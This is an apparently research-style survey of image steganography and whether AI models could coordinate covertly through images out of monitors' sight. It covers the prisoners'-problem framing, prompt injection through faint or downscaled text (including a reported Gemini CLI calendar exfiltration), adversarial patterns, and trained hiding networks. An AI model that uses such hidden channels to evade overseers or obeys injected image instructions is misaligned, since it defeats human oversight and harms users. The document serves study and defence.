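# Hidden machine-readable messages in images and covert coordination between AI systems

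## What a hidden message in an image is, and the argument to be tested

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking object so that nobody suspects a message exists. The object can be a letter, a recording or a stream of network traffic, though *Steganography & Watermarking* (Krzyzanowski, 2024) calls images arguably the most common choice. For most of the subject's history, people both sent and received the messages. Today many images are processed by software, in particular vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Attackers have already steered such models by hiding text in a picture where the user could not see it. The question is whether two models could also use pictures to pass messages to each other while the people in charge of them see only the pictures.

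*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) outlines a related hypothetical case. Two AI agents and a human user post on a shared message board. The agents use their posts to coordinate on deceiving the user, while an overseer reads everything and finds nothing wrong. Somebody has planted backdoors in both agents beforehand, which makes this coordination much easier. The paper describes its subject as threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that are "not yet widely observed in practice".

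### The prisoners and the warden

The standard model of hidden communication is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983 and Anderson retold in 1996, with digital files in mind, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. Every message between them passes through the warden, Willy, who will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees anything in cipher, so they have to hide the cipher inside letters that look innocent. Willy knows how the hiding method works but doesn't have the key, the secret information that Alice and Bob share and that tells the receiver where or how to read the message.

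For AI systems, Alice is the model that sends an image, Bob is the model that receives it, and Willy is the monitor, the person or program that inspects what passes between them. An image without a hidden message is a cover image, and an image with one is a stego image. Testing images for signs of a hidden message is called steganalysis.

Simmons's real application was verifying arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country wanted to put sensors in the other's nuclear facilities. A sensor was supposed to report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to work out how the other's equipment might hide the location in permitted readings. This is arguably closer to the AI case than the jail is, because the host can inspect everything that a machine built by somebody else transmits and still miss information hidden in it.

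A passive monitor only inspects messages, while an active monitor also alters them before passing them on. American postal censors altered messages in the Second World War by deleting lovers' X's from letters and rephrasing telegrams. Anderson tells of a censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" in a telegram about somebody's father, and the reply asked whether the father was dead or deceased. A monitor of AI systems has options that a censor lacks. The formal model in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) allows for a monitor that reads each agent's internal state and simulates the agent, and for active monitors that insert their own messages.

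### Encryption, watermarks and covert channels

Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence, which is often not enough. As Anderson points out, encrypted traffic between a soldier and a hostile government is incriminating even if nobody can read it. An overseer of AI agents could likewise forbid any message it cannot decrypt, and to communicate secretly the agents would then have to make their messages look like something else. A sender can easily combine the two techniques by encrypting a message and then hiding the result.

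Watermarking uses many of the same methods for a different purpose. The owner of an image wants a mark that an attacker cannot remove, and may not mind if people know it is there. Much of what researchers know about how hidden data survives changes to an image comes from work on watermarks.

The term "covert channel" comes from Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three classes: storage such as files, legitimate channels, and covert channels, which were not intended for transferring information. His example of a covert channel is the load on the computer. The program varies how hard it works, and another program on the same machine reads the message from the changes in speed. The bill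 for the service is a legitimate channel because the owner has to get a copy, but the program can still encode data in it.

In Lampson's terms, an image that one agent openly sends to another is, like the bill, a legitimate channel with something extra inside. The timing of the images would be a covert channel. Later writers use the term more loosely, and *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) treats the bill itself as a covert channel. "Hidden channel" is a convenient wider term for any regular way of passing information through images that the overseer does not know of or cannot read.

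### Payload, robustness and detectability

Three quantities describe a hidden message in an image. Payload is the number of hidden bits in the image. Robustness is the share of the payload that survives after someone compresses, resizes, screenshots or redraws it. Detectability is how well a monitor can tell stego images from cover images, either by eye or with a statistical test. An image can look normal to the eye and still fail a statistical test, so *Towards Imperceptible JPEG Image Hiding* (2025) measures the two kinds of detectability separately.

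The simplest method of hiding, which uses the least significant bit, shows how the three quantities pull against each other. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue:

512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 colour values

Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which a computer stores as eight binary digits. Flipping the last digit changes the value by only 1, for example from 200 (11001000) to 201 (11001001). The sender overwrites the last digit of each value with the next bit of the message, which leaves the picture looking untouched, and the receiver reads those digits back in order. At one bit per value, the image holds 786,432 bits, or 98,304 bytes, which is roughly 16,000 words of English.

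Then somebody saves the picture as a JPEG. This kind of compression describes each small block of the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds off the fine ones. An invisible mark is easiest to hide in faint, fine detail, and as *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) explains, lossy compression discards that same detail. At ordinary quality settings, many colour values change by a few steps, which makes their last digits nearly random. About half of the digits still match the message by chance, but the receiver cannot tell which half, so one compression destroys almost the whole payload.

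*A Technical Review on Comparison and Estimation of Steganographic Tools* (2025) accordingly rates the method high on capacity and low on robustness. The method also does poorly on detectability, because steganalysis can find changes that the eye can't see, even when the sender uses only a small part of the available space.

Larger changes to an image are more likely to survive compression but easier to detect. Repeating each bit in several places also helps the message survive, but it reduces the payload. *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes a method explicitly meant for small payloads that must stay undetected, rather than for sustained communication.

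A key can limit what an active monitor, Willy, can do to a hidden message. Anderson observes that if Alice can add a certain amount of noise without spoiling the picture, so can Willy. But without the key, Willy does not know which part of the noise matters. If the message is closely bound up with the picture, he can therefore shrink the payload but not erase it, although he can replace the message with noise if the two separate cleanly.

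Robustness figures from different papers are hard to compare. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* warns that a nominal setting such as "JPEG quality 50" does different amounts of damage depending on the software and the picture, so an error rate means little without a measure of that damage.

Schroeder de Witt argues that a hidden channel with a tiny payload can still do harm once sender and receiver can reason strategically. Unlike an ordinary program, a strategic one can choose the most damaging fact in a customer's record, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and leak it in the only available bit. This would undermine Lampson's suggestion that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might settle for limiting the capacity of the covert channels.

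This is an argument, not an experimental result. It applies only if both parties already have the same idea of which question the bit answers. When the harm is spread across a long record, reducing the payload still protects the customer. But the argument means that knowing "only a few bits survive" is less reassuring than it sounds.

### How models take in and produce images

A vision-language model processes an image in groups of pixels rather than one pixel at a time. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for the Claude models, software first shrinks any image that exceeds the model's limits. On recent models, a 3840 by 2160 pixel image is reduced to 2576 by 1449. The model then processes the image in square patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which counts as one visual token, the counterpart of a word fragment in text. A 512 by 512 image needs 19 patches in each direction,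 or 361 in all.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 256 patches for the same image, and by default it takes the 3840 by 2160 picture at full size. So two models from different companies can receive the same file in noticeably different form, which makes it harder to send a signal in the fine detail.

A Claude patch covers 2,352 colour values and reaches the model as a unit, so a model cannot simply read off the last digits in the example above by looking. An agent that can also run code, however, can open the file and extract the exact numbers. Neither company's models receive text in the file's metadata, such as a caption field, through their vision.

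Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, a widely used one, does this in compressed form. As Bauer and colleagues describe it, the generator works on a latent, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, and a decoder turns the latent into a 512 by 512 image only at the end. The decoder expands 16,384 numbers into 786,432 colour values, a factor of 48. The same starting noise and prompt give the same picture every time.

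A language model usually gets a picture by sending a written request to an image generator. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, calls a separate image tool. The request determines what the picture shows, but gives its writer little control over individual pixels.

Language models can also draw by writing code. *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 responds to requests for images by writing SVG, a text format that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. A browser renders the list as an ordinary picture. Anthropic states in its guide that Claude cannot generate images, which is true in the sense that it cannot make pixels.

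Here the model controls every attribute of every shape, so it could put a message into visible features that no viewer would think to question. Such a message does not depend on faint detail, so it might survive compression that erases 98,000 bytes of last digits, but it would be very short by comparison.

### The argument in five premises

The suspicion that AI systems might communicate through pictures unnoticed bundles several claims together. Separated out, they are:

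1. Models read signals in images that people miss.
2. Models can write such signals.
3. Two models can settle on the same code without arranging it.
4. They would have reason to use it.
5. The signal would escape detection and survive handling.

If all five hold, models that exchange images could coordinate behind their overseers' backs without any human having set it up.

An impressive demonstration of hiding can make the third premise easy to overlook. Motwani and colleagues explain that a sender and receiver must share a set of possible messages, a rule for encoding them and a rule for decoding them before they can communicate. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of hidden messages in text, identifies reaching this shared understanding as the main difficulty. Frontier agents can now understand and build sophisticated schemes. Agents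 working separately often chose the same broad family of methods, but they had limited success in matching the exact scheme in a single attempt without prior contact.

Motwani and colleagues support the fourth premise with a simple model. It divides an agent's objective into a main goal, such as the return on a portfolio, and conditions on how to reach it, such as a ban on fraud. If colluding improves performance on the main goal and the conditions penalize only collusion that somebody detects, secret collusion scores higher than honest work. A badly specified objective is therefore enough to give an agent a reason to collude secretly, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. How often real tasks fit this model is an open empirical question.

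The two requirements in the fifth premise conflict, given the trade-offs above. How fully a sender must meet each one depends on the monitor. A passive monitor can only detect the message, while an active one may destroy it without detecting it.

Some of the danger remains even if the whole argument fails. A person who wants two agents to leak information can give them the code and tell them to use it, which makes the third and fourth premises unnecessary. The claim that models might start doing this on their own depends on all five premises, which can be tested in turn, starting with what models detect in an image that people do not.

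## Images that people and models read differently

Plenty of evidence supports Premise 1, that models read signals in images that people miss, because attackers have an obvious use for such signals. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model obeys them instead of its user. In an image, this works best when the user can't see the instructions.

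A picture can contain text that is too faint or small for people to notice, or text that appears only after software shrinks the picture. It can also contain a pattern of slightly altered pixels that changes the model's answer without using any text. These methods differ in how well they hide the signal from people and in how much the sender has to know about the receiver.

### Faint and tiny text

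Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested faint text on 500 photographs of cats and dogs. Llava-Next-72B, an open vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, had to pick each animal's breed from four options, and it was right 91.0% of the time on the original photos. Zhu's program then added to each photo an instruction to give one particular wrong answer. It wrote the text over evenly coloured parts of the photo, in a slightly different shade.

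The model gave the planted answer more often when the shade was allowed to differ more. With a difference of at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, it gave that answer for 37.6% of the photos. This rose to 65.4% with a limit of 16 steps and 76.6% with a limit of 32. But a viewer could well notice a 32-step difference on a plain background, since it is an eighth of the whole range. Zhu's example of text that is hard to see uses 8 steps, and Zhu judged its visibility by eye instead of testing viewers.

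Zhu also compared models of different sizes, using plainly visible instructions on a photo of a tiger. Every model could read the text, but only the large ones, such as Llava-Next-72B and GPT-4, obeyed it. An attacker needs a model to both read and obey the text, but a hidden channel only requires a receiver that can read it, because a receiver that expects a message doesn't have to mistake it for an order.

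Not every model can read text in pictures. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that three older open models failed to recognise even black words on a white background. Current models are far better. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven of them on random five-character codes, printed in black on a white label. On an image of 1024 by 768 pixels, all seven could read capitals of 6 pixels or less at least half the time. When the text was much too small, they almost never claimed to have read it, so a receiving model would usually detect that it had missed something.

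Vohra and Xu predict that Claude Sonnet 5.5 needs capitals at least 11 pixels tall to read text in a photo of 7680 by 4320 pixels. Text of that size can be easier for the model to read than for a person. A monitor 1920 pixels wide shows the whole photo at a quarter of its width and height, so the capitals appear less than 3 pixels tall. Claude's software shrinks the photo by a factor of about 3, so the model gets them at nearly 4 pixels. A person may miss the text when looking at the whole photo, but zooming in makes it obvious.

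### Text that appears when software shrinks the picture

Shrinking can also create a message that isn't legible at full size, however closely the viewer looks. Suppose that software reduces a picture from 2048 by 2048 pixels to 512 by 512. The simplest method, called nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block of 4 by 4 and throws away the other 15:

1 ÷ 16 = 6.25%

These 6.25% of the pixels determine everything the model sees, so somebody who knows which ones they are can put a different picture in them. At full size, the eye blends each of them with its neighbours, so darkening one pixel by 160 steps darkens its 16-pixel block by an average of only 10 steps. The small version keeps the full 160-step change.

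If the software averaged all 16 pixels equally, the small version would show the same faint change as the large one, and the trick would fail. Many common methods blend neighbouring pixels but weight some more than others, which can be enough for the trick to work.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits' account of its own tests, describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool. A user gave the tool a harmless-looking picture. The shrunken version contained instructions, and the model followed them and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The tool did not ask for confirmation because the default settings of a connected service approved every action in advance. The firm also got the attack to work on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android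 phone, and Genspark, an AI product from another company.

Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received a smaller one, so even an attentive user was looking at the wrong image. Trail of Bits recommends either limiting the size of uploads and never shrinking them, or showing users exactly what the model receives. Shrinking is a poor way to hide a message from a monitor who knows about it, because the monitor can read the message in plain text by looking at the smaller version.

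The sender also has to know whether and how the receiver's software shrinks large pictures. Software libraries implement the same scaling method differently, so Trail of Bits had to use test patterns to identify each product's version before attacking it. Claude's software shrinks large pictures, and Vohra and Xu found in 2026 that Gemini behaves as if its software does too. But GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra by default either take a picture at full size or reject it, so there is no shrinking step to exploit.

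An image's size can affect which text a model reads in it, even when people can read all of the text. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which thin outlined letters lie on top of softly shaded ones that spell something else. Ten volunteers could read both texts in 96.0% of the images. Six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families usually read the outlined text but got the shaded text right in at most 1% of cases, even when the prompt explained where to look. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read 93.7% to 100% of the shaded texts.

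People did better than models here. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports a similar gap for altered Chinese idioms and English words, which people read easily and models often could not. So premise 1 doesn't mean that models simply see more than people do. A monitor that uses a model to check images will miss things that a person would catch, and may miss text that another model reads at a different image size.

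### Patterns with no text in them

In the remaining case, Zhang and colleagues altered pictures containing no words so that a model would answer questions about them with a particular slant. One picture was a chart of a share price falling steeply. When a user asked how the fall might affect investors' confidence, the model normally answered that it could hurt confidence. When the chart contained a hidden pattern for positive spin, the model described the fall as an opportunity to buy at a lower price.

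A vision-language model converts both the picture and the user's question into lists of numbers and feeds them to the same language model. The lists for text can come only from a fixed vocabulary, while those for a picture can vary almost continuously. A picture can therefore affect the language model like an instruction that no sequence of words expresses.

To find such a picture, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions about an ordinary image and answers with the desired slant. An optimisation program then calculated how a small change to each colour value would affect the target model's chance of giving those answers, adjusted the pixels, and repeated the process many times. This took 1 to 3.5 hours per image on specialised hardware.

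The researchers tried 12 aims on 15 pictures and three open models, and tested the results with questions that the optimiser had not used. The table shows how often answers from MiniGPT-4, one of the three models, met five of the aims.

| Aim | Original picture | Original picture and a written instruction | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% | 61% | 44% |
| Negative tone | 16% | 16% | 33% |
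| Answer in Spanish | 0% | 79% | 80% |
| Republican bias | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| Promote a cryptocurrency | 0% | 36% | 51% |

The pattern was more effective than a written instruction for some aims. LLaVA, another of the models, answered in Spanish 21% of the time with the pattern and 1% of the time when told to. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the pattern recovered an ability of the underlying language model that later training had suppressed. The pattern failed for other aims. For example, it raised the share of LLaVA's answers with a negative tone only from 3% to 5%. ChatGPT judged about 96% of all answers to be relevant to the question and the picture, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

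It is less clear whether a user would notice the pattern itself. The altered pictures scored only about 0.35 against the originals on a standard similarity measure, where identical pictures score 1. Halving the permitted change cut positive answers from 44% to 26%. The effect is also fragile, since ordinary JPEG compression reduced positive answers to 23%, close to the 18% for an untouched picture.

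### Why models respond to what people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for such patterns in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They studied classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into fixed classes. Photographs contain many regularities that help tell a cat from a dog but that people don't perceive. Training rewards a classifier only for being right, so the classifier uses these regularities along with the ears and tails.

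Their definition starts from a feature *f*, which assigns a number to each picture *x*. It might measure how furry the picture looks. With two classes, the correct label *y* is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an opponent has made the worst change δ out of a permitted set of small changes:

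E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on normal images but can mislead a model after a small adversarial change. For example, suppose a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.3, and a change too small to see can lower that agreement by 0.5. Under attack, the agreement becomes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class.

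Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each photo a barely visible pattern that made a trained classifier assign it to another class, then changed the label to that class. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled, with a photo of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new classifier on these photos from scratch and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

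A little visible information did leak into the patterns, and this could have helped the new classifier. But in a second version of the experiment, every image of the same true class got the same wrong label, so every visible clue pointed to the wrong class. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned from the patterns.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in the way natural features are. If they were, it argues, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

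*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial pattern that the original theory treated as one. Some use regularities in the data, which other models trained on the same data are likely to pick up. Others exploit a weakness specific to one trained model. The researchers applied slight crops, rotations and colour shifts to images of both kinds. Ordinary adversarial images, which mostly used the shared regularities, kept their false class 95.1% of the time. Images designed not to work on other models kept it only 3.9% of the time.

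If this carries over from small classifiers to vision-language models, a secret channel would be hard to make both private and robust. Slight changes to the image would destroy a pattern that only one model responds to, and other models, including a monitor's, would also respond to a sturdier one.

Current image encoders, the part of a vision-language model that turns a picture into numbers, can also pick up differences that people miss when no attacker is involved. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested whether the output of 47 encoders reveals how a photo was processed. The differences were often too subtle to see. Encoders trained on pictures paired with captions, the type common in vision-language models, revealed the most. Using the output of some of these, a simple classifier identified the level of JPEG compression, out of six, more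 than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The information therefore reaches the encoder's output, but the study doesn't show that the language model behind it could report the compression level.

### Whether one model's patterns work on another

Two agents that exchange images may be different models, so it matters whether a pattern made for one also affects the other. For several years, the evidence suggested that attackers could not rely on this. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes attempts, across more than 40 models, to find single images that would make many of them drop their safety rules. An image that worked on one model rarely worked on others. The self-interpreting images made on MiniGPT-4 carried over to several other open models but transferred poorly to GPT-4o, where those meant to produce positive answers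 lowered the share of such answers from 28% to 23%.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two networks can give the same answer to every input but represent the input differently inside, as if one had rotated the other's coordinate system. Any change to the input affects both equally, but a change to one network's internal numbers points in an unrelated direction when copied into the other. If the internal representation has *H* dimensions and the rotation is random, the size of the copied change's effect is on average about √(2 ÷ π*H*) of the original, or about 1.2% for *H* = 4,096, and the change is as likely to push the wrong way as the right one.

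Some researchers argue that a picture affects a language model more like a change to its internal numbers than like normal input, because the model's native input is text. In their experiments, text attacks transferred between vision-language models, but image attacks did so only when the models' internal representations were closely aligned. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports consistent results. With the language model held fixed, patterns made for an ordinary encoder had almost no effect through encoders trained to resist attacks, but patterns transferred more easily among the resistant encoders.

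More recent attacks do work on models other than the ones used to create them. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used only open models to alter 1,000 pictures so that each would look like a different picture to a model. In August 2026 they had five commercial models describe the altered pictures. An attack counted as a success if a judge model rated the description at least moderately similar to the description of the other picture. The average success rate was 66.7%, with 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accessed through the companies' ordinary websites, all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

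These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier failures, because the aims are different. Overriding a model's safety rules means controlling what the language model does. Making a panda look like a dog only changes what the picture seems to show, and for that task, models trained on similar photographs probably share many of the features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Some models still resist. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports success rates of about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision and over 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, both small open models.

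An altered panda picture that models describe as a dog carries little information. If a receiver could tell all 1,000 target pictures apart, each altered image would carry about 10 bits, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. The test by Jia and colleagues required only rough similarity, so the payload they demonstrated is smaller. If GPT, Claude and Gemini all misdescribe a picture in the same way, a monitor could detect this by asking any of them for a description and comparing it with what a person sees.

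### From reading to writing

Premise 1 therefore holds for current models, although tiny text and shrunken text are hidden only from people who don't look in the right place. Premise 2 doesn't follow from it, because none of these experiments gives evidence that a model that reads such signals can also write them. The models only received the images. Zhu's program placed the faint text, people at a security firm designed the pictures for shrinking with software they had written for the purpose, and optimisers produced the wordless patterns.

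Models are better at reading hidden messages than producing them, especially when the messages are wordless patterns. The optimiser can create these patterns because it can calculate how every pixel affects a model's output. A model in normal use can't make this calculation for its own encoder, so it can respond to a "dog" pattern every time without being able to describe or produce the pattern.

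Premise 1 does support premise 2 in one way, because it means the receiver needs no special training. To send a hidden signal, a model would only have to produce something that other models already pick up. How hard that is depends on the signal. For faint text, the model must control colours and positions, which it can do when it draws by writing code, and judge what people will overlook. For text that appears when the image is shrunk, it must control individual pixels and know what software the receiver uses. An agent that can run programs could control individual pixels, but a model that only sends a written request to an image generator could not.

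To make wordless patterns that models can read, an agent would need an open model to test them on, suitable hardware and possibly hours of computing per image. It could then run an optimiser, as a person would, to generate the patterns. Somebody would probably have to train a network before it could produce them directly.

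## Neural networks trained or adapted to hide data in images

Premise 2, that models can write signals people miss, is easiest to establish for networks trained only for this. Since 2017, researchers have trained pairs of networks in which one writes a message into a picture and the other reads it back. The method works well enough that Google now marks its AI-generated images this way. For the suspicion about AI agents, though, it matters whether a network can start hiding data without anyone intending it, or only if someone trains or programs it to.

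### How two networks learn a code

Many current systems follow the design in *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018). An encoder takes a cover image and a string of bits, and outputs a stego image of the same size. It copies the whole string to every position in the image, so it can write any part of the message anywhere. A decoder receives only the stego image. It detects signs of the bits across the whole image, averages them, and converts the result back into a string of bits. The averaging lets it handle images of different sizes, including cropped ones.

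Both networks start with random settings, so at first the encoder makes meaningless changes and the decoder guesses. Training then tries to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = message error + *a* × image distortion + *b* × detectability

The message error is the average squared difference between the original bits and the decoder's output. The image distortion is the average squared difference between the colour values of the cover and stego images. The detectability term comes from a third network, the adversary, which learns to tell stego images from cover images and raises the encoder's loss when it succeeds. The researchers choose the weights *a* and *b*.

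If training minimized only the message error, the encoder could paint a bar code over the picture, and if it minimized only the distortion, the encoder would return the picture unchanged. The weights on these two terms determine where training ends up between these extremes. Suppose a slight adjustment to the encoder would lower the message error by 0.02 and raise the distortion by 0.01. If *a*, the weight on the distortion, is 1, the adjustment lowers the loss by 0.01, so training makes it. If *a* is 3, the adjustment would raise the loss by 0.01, so training changes the encoder in the opposite direction.

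To find such adjustments, the training program calculates how each setting in both networks affects the loss. It traces the decoder's mistakes back through the pixels of the stego image and into the encoder. The optimisers that produce adversarial patterns make a similar calculation, but they change only the image, whereas this training also changes the decoder. HiDDeN grew out of this parallel, on the reasoning that if an invisible pattern can make a network misclassify an image, a similar pattern should be able to carry information.

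Training the two networks together also establishes what the signals mean, which is the difficulty that premise 3 raises for separate agents. The networks learn the code without anyone designing it, and it seems to differ each time they are trained. A detection program with access to a trained encoder recognised its images with 98% accuracy. But a program trained on five encoders did no better than chance against a sixth that had the same design and training data but started from different random settings. The trained networks therefore work like a key that the sender and receiver share.

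### Why simulated damage makes a message robust

HiDDeN places a noise layer between the encoder and decoder during training, which blurs, crops or otherwise damages each stego image before it reaches the decoder. Without this layer, the encoder could store the message in detail that compression would destroy, and the loss would be no higher. The damage causes decoding errors when the message depends on such fragile detail. These errors raise the loss, so the encoder learns to store the message in changes that survive the damage.

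JPEG compression needs a workaround during training because it rounds numbers. A tiny change before the rounding usually makes no difference afterwards, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the encoder. Instead of rounding, the researchers deleted the fine patterns that JPEG rounds off most heavily, which has a similar effect.

The tests used 30-bit messages in images of 128 by 128 pixels. Networks trained on undamaged images recovered 50% of the bits after real JPEG compression, which is no better than guessing. Training with the substitute for JPEG compression raised this to 85%.

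The more robust messages needed larger changes to the picture. The typical change in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, grew from about 1.5 steps in the networks trained without damage to the images to 8 or 9 steps in those trained to withstand JPEG compression. Even 85% of bits received correctly was too low to be of much use. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that the receiver can repair mistakes. The researchers estimated that the code they considered would restore the whole message if at least 95% of the bits arrived correctly, but would rarely do so at 90%.

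### From whole pictures to a few reliable bits

Early systems varied widely in how much they hid. A year before HiDDeN, *Hiding Images in Plain Sight* (Baluja, 2017) hid an entire colour photograph inside another of the same size. One network turned the secret picture into features that are easier to store, such as edges. A second merged these into the cover image, and a third recovered the secret picture. The loss added the error in the cover image to a weighted error in the secret one.

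On 1,000 pairs of photographs, with errors in the cover and the secret picture weighted equally, Baluja's network changed the cover's colour values by an average of 3.0 steps and recovered the secret picture with an average error of 3.2. In Baluja's comparison, a cruder method that overwrites the last four binary digits of each cover value with the first four of the secret gave average errors of 5.4 for the cover and 4.0 for the secret.

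*A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) gives Baluja's payload as 24 bits per pixel, compared with less than 0.5 for HUGO, a well-known older method. This comparison overstates the network's advantage because the network recovered only an approximation of the secret picture. Small errors leave a photograph recognisable but would make a hidden password useless. Baluja did not expect so much hidden data to escape statistical analysis, and the survey uses the term "data hiding" in preference to "steganography" for such work.

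*SteganoGAN* (Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) hid arbitrary bits in images at up to 4.4 bits per pixel. At that rate, a 512 by 512 image would hold about 1.15 million bits, roughly 50% more than if the last binary digit of every colour value were overwritten. Photographs of cluttered scenes held more than photographs of open scenery.

This figure is probably too high. The researchers estimated the usable share of the bits as 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share that SteganoGAN's decoder gets wrong. With 10% errors, this formula gives 80%, but if the errors fall on bits at random, information theory limits the usable share to about 53% with any error-correcting code. The training also did not simulate compression or other damage to the stego image.

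*StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) gave up almost all of this capacity for robustness, so that a phone camera could read a hidden web link from a printed photograph. Its noise layer tilted, blurred and recoloured the picture, added noise and compressed it to imitate the effects of printing and photographing. The system hid 100 bits in an image of 400 by 400 pixels, about 7,000 times fewer bits per pixel than SteganoGAN.

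The researchers printed or displayed 105 test images on six printers and screens and photographed them with three cameras. The decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly across the 1,890 resulting photos. Error correction used nearly half the payload, leaving 56 bits for the link.

### Payload and robustness in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems hide somewhat more data than StegaStamp, and less visibly. The best-documented is Google's, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe in *SynthID-Image*. They tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of damage, including rotation, filters, noise and compression. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) compared systems that anyone can download, including PixelSeal and ChunkySeal. The table shows how many bits each system hides and how many it misreads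 after the image is damaged.

| System | Payload in bits | Damage | Bits read correctly | Average wrong bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 30 | JPEG, quality 50 | 85% | 4.5 |
| StegaStamp | 100 | Printing or display, then a photo | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| SynthID-O | 136 | 30 kinds, random strength | 99.59% | 0.6 |
| SynthID-O | 136 | 30 kinds, greatest strength | 98.07% | 2.6 |
| PixelSeal | 256 | JPEG, quality 75 | 98.8% | 3.1 |
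| ChunkySeal | 1,024 | JPEG, quality 75, on its worst photo collection | 78.9% | 216 |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but error correction can repair a handful of wrong bits, while correcting 216 would take up most of the payload. So a robust message currently has a few hundred bits. In ordinary text, 256 bits hold 32 characters, or fewer after error correction.

Longer messages can be recovered if the image is damaged less. *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization* (2026) hides 16,384 bits in a generated 512 by 512 image, but the message is recovered noticeably less accurately as JPEG compression increases. *MetaSeal* (2025) tried training an older design, HiDDeN, on longer messages of 512 bits, about the minimum for a cryptographic signature, but the decoder never learned to read them accurately.

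*Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) reports about 2.5 times PixelSeal's capacity, both under ordinary edits and under attempts to erase the message with diffusion models. Its method uses a secret key, and the extra capacity comes from a more efficient code rather than a larger network.

A system that survives one kind of damage also may not survive another. PixelSeal loses little to JPEG compression, but several other systems in the 2026 comparison failed completely when images were cropped to half their width and height. Adobe's TrustMark read 51% of the bits correctly after that crop, which is close to chance.

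Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Stego Battlefield*, which compared 12 neural methods for hiding harmful pictures or text in images. Making the changes invisible was fairly easy, but getting the content through intact was much harder, and the processing that social media platforms apply to uploads could destroy it. Training a network on a simulation of that processing prevented some of this damage, but took up to 153 hours.

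### Watermarks as an authorised hidden channel

Most of the robust systems in the table are watermarks. The same network design, such as HiDDeN's, can be used for watermarking or steganography, depending on the length of the message and the damage simulated in training. Unlike a secret message, a watermark still works if its owner announces it publicly.

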